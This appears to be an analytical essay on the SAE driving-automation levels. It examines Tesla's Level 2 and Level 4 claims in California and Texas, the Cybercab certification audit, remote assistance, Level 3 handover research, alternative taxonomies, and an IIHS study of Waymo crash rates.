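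The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to manufacture and to sell cars for 30 days each. The DMV permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name Autopilot before the sales suspension would take effect. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name Full Self-Driving. In January 2026 it discontinued Autopilot in the United States and Canada, according to Electrek (2026), and in February it moved Full Self-Driving from a one-off price of $8,000 to a subscription at $99 a month. The California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed on 17 February that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep both licences.

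The sentence about trips with no action from the driver starts with what the system "is designed to" do. J3016 assigns levels by design, so a reader who knew the standard could have taken the sentence as a claim to Level 4 or 5. However, J3016 also takes instructions into account, and Tesla's instructions told drivers to supervise. Level 2 was therefore the correct classification of the product as sold. Tesla gave the regulator that level, but its advertising was inaccurate because it described a different product.

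### The Texas declaration

Tesla opened its Robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with safety monitors in the front passenger seats and other cars following. A month earlier, Musk had predicted that there would probably be 1,000 robotaxis "within a few months". The first rides without a monitor took place on 22 January 2026, according to InsideEVs (2026).

On 28 May 2026, when Texas began enforcing its authorization law, the state published the first official fleet counts. Waymo had 577 vehicles, Avride had 317, Tesla had 42, all Model Ys, and Amazon's Zoox had 35. According to The Next Web's *Tesla has 42 robotaxis in Texas. Waymo has 577* (2026), Tesla had certified its own cars as Level 4 after telling regulators that most Teslas had Level 2 systems. Tesla did so implicitly, by applying for an authorization meant for Level 4 and 5 vehicles, because the Texas application has no question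 about the level.

The counts changed quickly, and by 17 November Tesla had 1,507 vehicles on the Texas register to Waymo's 1,321 (IT之家, *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半*, 2026). Tesla's declared level was the same as when it had 42. About half of its vehicles were Cybercabs, two-seaters without a steering wheel or pedals that entered service in September. A registered car is not necessarily carrying passengers. By the end of the month the register listed 1,107 Cybercabs, but riders had logged only 518 of them (Hale, *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*, 2026). In one week of October, Tesla drove more miles than Waymo in Austin, but Waymo drove seven times as many as Tesla nationally (Lambert, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, 2026).

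#### Can similar cars have two levels?

The driving feature in a customer's Model Y is Level 2, and the one in a similar Model Y in the Austin taxi fleet is Level 4. The Next Web asked whether this meant that the same vehicles had different capability levels in different jurisdictions. J3016 allows similar cars to have different levels because it assigns levels to features, not cars. The difference doesn't come from location, since the customer's feature is Level 2 in both Texas and China.

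The driving features in Tesla's customer cars and its taxis can share most of their software and still differ in design intent. Tesla instructs customers to supervise the feature, which they can use on whatever roads they choose. It operates the taxis itself, within a limited service area, for passengers who take no part in the driving. If the taxi is designed to handle every failure in that area by bringing itself to a safe stop, its feature is Level 4, while the one in the customer's car remains Level 2 even if it drives just as well.

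This only shows that Tesla's declaration could be correct. Tesla has not disclosed how it determined that any of the Austin fleet is Level 4, and it did not answer CNBC's questions. To check the label, outsiders would need to know the ODD, what the taxi does when a sensor fails or a road is closed, how its software differs from the customer version, and what the remote staff do.

The remote staff's role matters most. An empty driver's seat is good evidence that nobody in the car provides the fallback, and better evidence than Tesla had in 2025, when monitors were still on board. But a remote employee could still provide the fallback, which would make the feature Level 3. So similar cars can legitimately have different levels in principle, and the taxis that run empty make the higher level plausible. There is not enough public information to determine whether Tesla has applied the definition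 correctly.

### The Cybercab is a separate dispute

On 3 September 2026, the day the Cybercab entered service, NHTSA opened an audit of how Tesla had certified that the car meets federal vehicle-safety standards. This self-certification is separate from a company's own claim about its SAE level, though the two are easy to confuse. The standards deal with equipment such as brakes and mirrors and do not assign SAE levels. NHTSA estimates that the audit covers 1,000 vehicles (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). It does not include the Model Y taxis, which have ordinary controls.

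A week later NHTSA ordered Tesla to answer 21 requests under oath, with penalties of up to $139 million for failing to answer fully and truthfully, according to *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (Lambert, 2026). One problem for Tesla is that the Cybercab lacks the foot control for the service brakes that one standard requires. Tesla replied by the extended deadline of 30 October, but the public version of its answer is a single sentence declaring the whole file confidential (Rivers, 2026, *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*).

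Zoox had also certified its own vehicle without driving controls, but it withdrew the certification after an NHTSA investigation. It later obtained a federal exemption, which limits a company to 2,500 vehicles a year. In *Analysis-Musk pushes regulatory limits with Tesla’s Cybercab robotaxi service*, Roy (2026) also quoted former NHTSA officials who warned that the agency does not always win such disputes in court.

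Whether a Cybercab complies with equipment rules, such as the one on brake pedals, is a separate question from whether it is Level 4 or drives well. But NHTSA asked Tesla which standards it considers inapplicable to a car with no driver. If Tesla argues that some standards do not apply for that reason, it is relying on the claim that the system does all the driving. A ruling in Tesla's favour would not establish that the claim was true of the taxis on the road.

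### Why companies claim low and claim high

A system classified at a lower level usually faces fewer regulatory requirements. California requires a permit to test a Level 3, 4 or 5 system on public roads, and permit holders have to report collisions. By describing City Streets as Level 2, Tesla could try it out with customers at the wheel without needing that permit. NHTSA also requires fewer crash reports for Level 2 systems, and the person behind the wheel remains the driver if something goes wrong.

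Buyers and investors reward claims that a car will drive itself. Tesla's Full Self-Driving option cost $8,000, and customers were paying in large part for the expectation that the car would later drive itself. The Los Angeles Times noted that Tesla raised more than $2 billion in 2019 after Musk had made several robotaxi predictions that did not come true, though the timing doesn't prove that the predictions brought in the money. Still, investors care about the subject. Tesla's shares rose more than 5% on the day the Cybercab launched, according to the Associated Press' *Tesla launches steering-wheel-free Cybercabs in Austin* (2026). A company also risks less with an optimistic forecast than with a false statement to a regulator, because American securities law gives considerable protection to forward-looking statements with suitable warnings.

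In Texas, however, Tesla claimed Level 4 to a regulator. It had good reason to, since a Level 2 taxi needs a driver and the Level 4 authorization lets the company operate without one. A company that removes the driver this way takes on the duties the driver used to have. Tesla accepted those duties for 42 taxis that it operated itself, but has not yet accepted them for the cars it sells.

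## Whether the levels can measure progress

When people hear that Tesla has moved from Level 2 to Level 4, or that nobody has reached Level 5, they usually take it as news about how far self-driving has come. That reading depends on three premises:

1. A system at a higher level is more capable than one at a lower level.
2. An observer can find out which level a system has.
3. The technology climbs the levels in order.

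If all three premises are true, the highest level anyone has reached measures the field's progress. Each premise is true in some cases, which is probably why the conclusion seems natural.

### Capability

The first premise holds if everything else is equal. Suppose a Level 3 system and a Level 4 system drive on the same motorway, at the same speeds and in the same weather. The Level 4 system must do everything the Level 3 system does and also reach a safe stop without human help, so it is more capable.

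Systems at different SAE levels usually differ in other ways too. In *A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving*, Betz, Lutwitzi and Peters (2024) describe testing the Level 3 motorway system from Mercedes-Benz. It needed a vehicle in front to follow, and it asked the driver to take over before roadworks and when it detected a wet road, cold or glare. Many Level 2 systems keep working in those conditions, with the driver supervising. It isn't obvious which kind of system is more capable, because the Level 3 system does more of the driving but the Level 2 systems work in more conditions.

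Waymo's robotaxi service has expanded greatly while remaining at Level 4. Its cars drove 74,000 miles with no human driver in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million there in 2024, according to company figures cited in Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger's *Rise of the machines* (2026). In November 2025 Waymo became the first company in the United States to offer driverless rides on freeways, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025). By May 2026 it had nearly 4,000 vehicles and provided more than 500,000 paid trips a week. Even removing the safety drivers had not changed the level, because Waymo's prototypes already counted as Level 4.

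Waymo's SAE level also did not change when its cars performed badly. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active roadworks closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets as well. It had already paused them in May, and in June it had told federal regulators of more than a dozen incursions into closed work zones.

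Stating the operational design domain (ODD) along with the level, as SAE advises, shows changes in the size of the domain but not in the quality of the driving. Waymo's label would have changed from "Level 4 on city streets and freeways" to "Level 4 on city streets", at least for the service it was allowed to run. But two cars with the same level and ODD can drive very differently. SAE International's 2021 text includes an example of a Level 4 vehicle that meets unannounced roadworks, detects that it cannot get past and requests a new path from a remote employee. A car that drives into the closure instead can have the same level and ODD.

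Using the highest level reached as the measure also has a problem. Decades before Waymo existed, airport shuttles had already reached Level 4, so the highest level has not changed throughout the history of the robotaxi.

### Remote help and what an observer can see

An empty driver's seat does not prove that a taxi is Level 4, because remote staff may be doing some of the work. J3016 distinguishes two kinds of remote help:

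- **Remote assistance** is information or advice for a car that has met a situation it cannot manage. The car still does all the driving. For example, it stops for an object in its lane, an employee looks through its cameras, sees an empty bag and tells it to proceed.
- **Remote driving** means that a person elsewhere steers, brakes or accelerates in real time, or performs the fallback.

In her interview with SAE International, committee chair Barbara Wendling applied this distinction to a taxi stuck behind a double-parked vehicle that it can pass only by crossing a double yellow line. A passenger would see the same manoeuvre whether an employee sent instructions and the taxi carried it out itself, which is Level 4, or the employee steered the taxi past with a joystick, which is Level 3.

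Tesla's remote operators have reportedly intervened in the driving of its taxis. If they only gave advice, that is consistent with Tesla's claim in Texas that the taxis are Level 4. If they steered, Wendling's example suggests Level 3, but Tesla may have a defence under the 2021 text. It describes a Level 4 delivery vehicle that has a failure and parks itself at the side of a campus road, after which a remote driver drives it back to its yard. The vehicle remains Level 4 because it made itself safe before anyone took over.

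Tesla's Level 4 claim therefore depends on whether its taxis would have reached a minimal risk condition if nobody had answered the call. A report that an operator steered a taxi counts against the claim, but it isn't conclusive without details of what the taxi had done first and what Tesla designed it to do. Federal crash data would not supply those details. Teoh and colleagues point out that the reporting category for remote operators covers both people who drive and people who only assist.

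On false claims, Wendling said that engineers know the difference between levels, and that a company promising Level 3 while selling Level 2 would face liability and complaints from competitors. These deterrents may work for a car that a customer owns, since the owner would soon notice having to pay attention every few seconds. But a taxi passenger has no comparable way to notice a remote driver. Watching taxis on the road cannot establish that a Level 4 label is right, although an outsider with good inside information could show that it is wrong.

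### The order of the levels

Automation in privately owned cars has roughly followed the order of the levels. Carmakers sold adaptive cruise control first, then combined it with lane centring, and a few later added Level 3 features for motorways. J3016 denies that the numbers imply an order, but clause 8.14 of the 2021 edition says the committee drew distinctions that allow "a step-wise progression through the levels".

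A robotaxi company has no reason to pass through Level 3, because it wants to operate without anyone in the driver's seat. It can start with a Level 4 design, test it with a safety driver and remove the driver when the system is good enough. Tesla likewise skipped Level 3, going from a Level 2 product for customers to a declared Level 4 taxi. A company could run a Level 3 taxi for a while with remote employees as the fallback, but it does not have to.

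Level 5 is supposed to be the end point of progress, but it is hard to see how anyone could show that a car had reached it. The 2026 wording refers to "all conditions in which humans can drive", and nobody can list those conditions, let alone test them all. Even with the exceptions that SAE allows, the car would have to handle every mountain track and unusual junction in a country.

Testing a car on a random sample of trips would give limited evidence that it can drive in all conditions, as Level 5 requires. If the car completed 3,000 trips, chosen at random from all the trips that people make, without a failure, a statistician could be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about one trip in a thousand. This would be strong evidence that the car is very useful, but rare conditions, which Level 5 also covers, would hardly appear in the sample. Failures wouldn't disprove the label either,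 since the level follows from the design. A maker could therefore declare Level 5 by designing a system with no ODD limits, even though no amount of driving could demonstrate it.

### The Level 3 handover

Critics in human-factors research, which studies how people work with machines, also object to the scale on safety grounds. In *Unsafe At Any Level* (2020), Canellas and Haga, who had both studied automation in aviation and military operations, argued that the levels encourage dangerous designs. They began with the case of Walter Huang, an engineer who died in 2018 when his Tesla hit a motorway barrier with Autopilot in use. Tesla said the crash could only have happened because Huang was not paying attention.

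Canellas and Haga replied that such inattention is predictable. They argued that engineers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the driver, which at Level 2 is mostly watching. Research going back to the 1950s shows that people cannot keep watching a machine for long. They lose track of the situation, trust the machine too much and gradually lose their skill. Then they have to take over at the worst moment, perhaps with no warning. Canellas and Haga compared this to joining a two-person team in which only your teammate has the instructions, you may have to finish the job at any time, and any failure is your fault.

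Level 3 has a handover problem because the user is allowed to stop watching the road. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) measured how long 26 drivers in a motorway simulator took to resume driving. Each driver either watched the automated system or read until it asked them to take over. The median time was about 4.6 seconds after watching and about 6.1 seconds after reading. Individual times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. A car at 70 mph travels about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds.

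The drivers were under no time pressure, so the slowest times do not show how drivers would respond in an emergency. In an earlier simulator experiment, Gold and colleagues (2013) warned drivers of an obstacle either five or seven seconds ahead. Drivers with the shorter warning reacted sooner but generally drove worse.

Wendling argued in defence that Level 3 does not permit a handover in an emergency. The vehicle must manage every safety-critical and time-critical situation before it passes control to the human. If manufacturers follow that rule, a takeover time of six seconds, or even twenty, need not be dangerous. However, SAE also expects the user to respond to a burst tyre, which is surely a critical situation, even if the system has not issued a request. The rule is therefore less complete than Wendling made it sound.

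Wendling also defended the scale more generally, saying of its critics that "we couldn't even be having these arguments without this framework". In *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles*, Fernández Llorca (2021) concedes much of the criticism, noting that J3016 doesn't specify what a safe transition between levels requires and calling Level 3 "rather confusing". But Fernández Llorca would also keep the levels, and would give the human a clearer role at each: an assisted driver at Levels 1 and 2, an assistant to the system at Level 3 and a passenger at Levels 4 and 5.

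Canellas and Haga argue convincingly that supervision is difficult, but less convincingly that the scale is the cause. Carmakers could have combined cruise control with lane centring without the scale, and drivers would have been just as bored. But the critique does weaken the idea that each higher level is an improvement. Performance on the road depends on how well the person and the system drive together, which a move from Level 2 to Level 3 could improve or worsen.

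### Other ways to classify

Betz and colleagues keep the SAE level as a measure of responsibility and add a short code for the ODD and a readiness score from 1 to 9. The code covers the country, other road users, road types, weather and light, speed and any special conditions. The score is adapted from the scale NASA uses for new technology. A score of 6 means a demonstration in a real vehicle with a safety driver, 7 means validation in the intended ODD with a safety driver, 8 means official approval and 9 means commercial use without a safety driver.

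Under this scheme, the removal of Waymo's safety drivers counts as progress, and the freeway ban would remove a road type from the code. But the code still depends on people getting the facts right. Betz and colleagues included highways when they coded Waymo's San Francisco service in 2024, more than a year before Waymo offered the public freeway rides there. The readiness score also stops at 9, so a fleet of ten taxis gets the same score as a fleet of 4,000.

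Mobileye, a supplier of driving systems, proposed a scheme based on what the human does. *A Unified Taxonomy for Automated Vehicles* (Warg, Thorsén and colleagues, 2023) lists its four categories as eyes-on/hands-on, eyes-on/hands-off, eyes-off/hands-off and no driver. These categories separate hands-free systems from other Level 2 systems, and buyers can understand them without reading a standard. The eyes-off category also requires the car to bring itself to a safe stop if the driver does not respond, which removes much of the handover problem. Mobileye's scheme contains no ODD or readiness score, so it is better as a label for buyers than as a measure of progress.

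Philip Koopman, a researcher in automated-vehicle safety, proposed another four categories, which Warg and colleagues also describe. One is vehicle testing, in which a trained safety driver is there to catch dangerous behaviour. A separate category for testing would stop a company from giving its prototype the same label as a finished driverless taxi.

Plainer words may not help the public much. *Towards a human centric taxonomy of automation types* used surveys to compare a consumer scheme with J3016 and found mixed benefits. People were best at telling the two extremes apart, so the paper suggests that two categories, "driving" and "riding", might be enough.

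Anyone interested in progress can also skip classification and count miles and crashes. The options differ in what they would have picked up at Waymo:

| Measure | Growth since 2020 | Freeway ban | Quality of driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE level | No change | No change | Not included |
| Level, ODD and readiness (Betz and colleagues) | New places and road types, but not fleet size | One road type fewer | Not included |
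| Mobileye's categories | No change once the driver is gone | No change | Not included |
| Driverless miles | Large increase | Fewer freeway miles | Not included |
| Crashes per mile | Not included | Only if the cars crash | Included, as far as crashes reflect it |

### What the crash rates show

Driverless miles are a good measure of scale, but a company can increase them by buying more cars, even if the cars drive no better. Crash rates come closer to measuring ability. In a study published in July 2026 by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas.

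The difficulty was making the two sets of crashes comparable. Robotaxi companies had to report even trivial scrapes to the federal government, whereas human drivers fail to report about half of their crashes to the police. Teoh and colleagues proceeded in these steps:

1. They took 1,692 federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents.
2. They excluded those that were not on a public road, were not really crashes or happened with the automation off, along with two that lacked a usable description. This left 736.
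3. They read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. The answer was yes or maybe for 22%.
4. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver. They divided that number by the roughly 50 million driverless miles that Waymo had published.

Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. The 95% confidence interval runs from 60% to 75% fewer crashes, so the overall difference is unlikely to be due to chance. All of the cars were Level 4, but their results varied by city. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), their crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

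The third step is the weakest because it relies on judgement and on descriptions that companies had partly redacted. Teoh and colleagues counted the "maybe" cases against Waymo, making the estimate more conservative, and earlier studies with other methods reached similar results. The locations are also only roughly comparable. The human figures cover whole urban areas, while Waymo served only parts of them, and nearly half of its crashes were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human ones.

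Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower than the human rate, but about half of the Waymo cars that crashed were empty, so there were fewer people who could be hurt. The study provides little evidence about deaths, because although Waymo had no fatal crashes, the human rate is only about one in 50 million miles.

The human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so Waymo could have a lower rate and still drive worse than a careful person. The result also does not apply to other Level 4 companies. Teoh and colleagues could not calculate a rate for Cruise or Zoox because neither company published the necessary mileage, and federal rules do not require them to. They recommend that companies report their miles every month, by location and by whether a human was supervising.

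The study also excluded freeways, where Waymo was not yet driving without a human, so it doesn't conflict with the California ban. Better crash data might not have revealed the problem behind the ban. Waymo said its three cars entered the closure on Route 101 without any injuries or collisions. Such trips don't add to a crash rate, but the DMV acted because the cars kept doing this.
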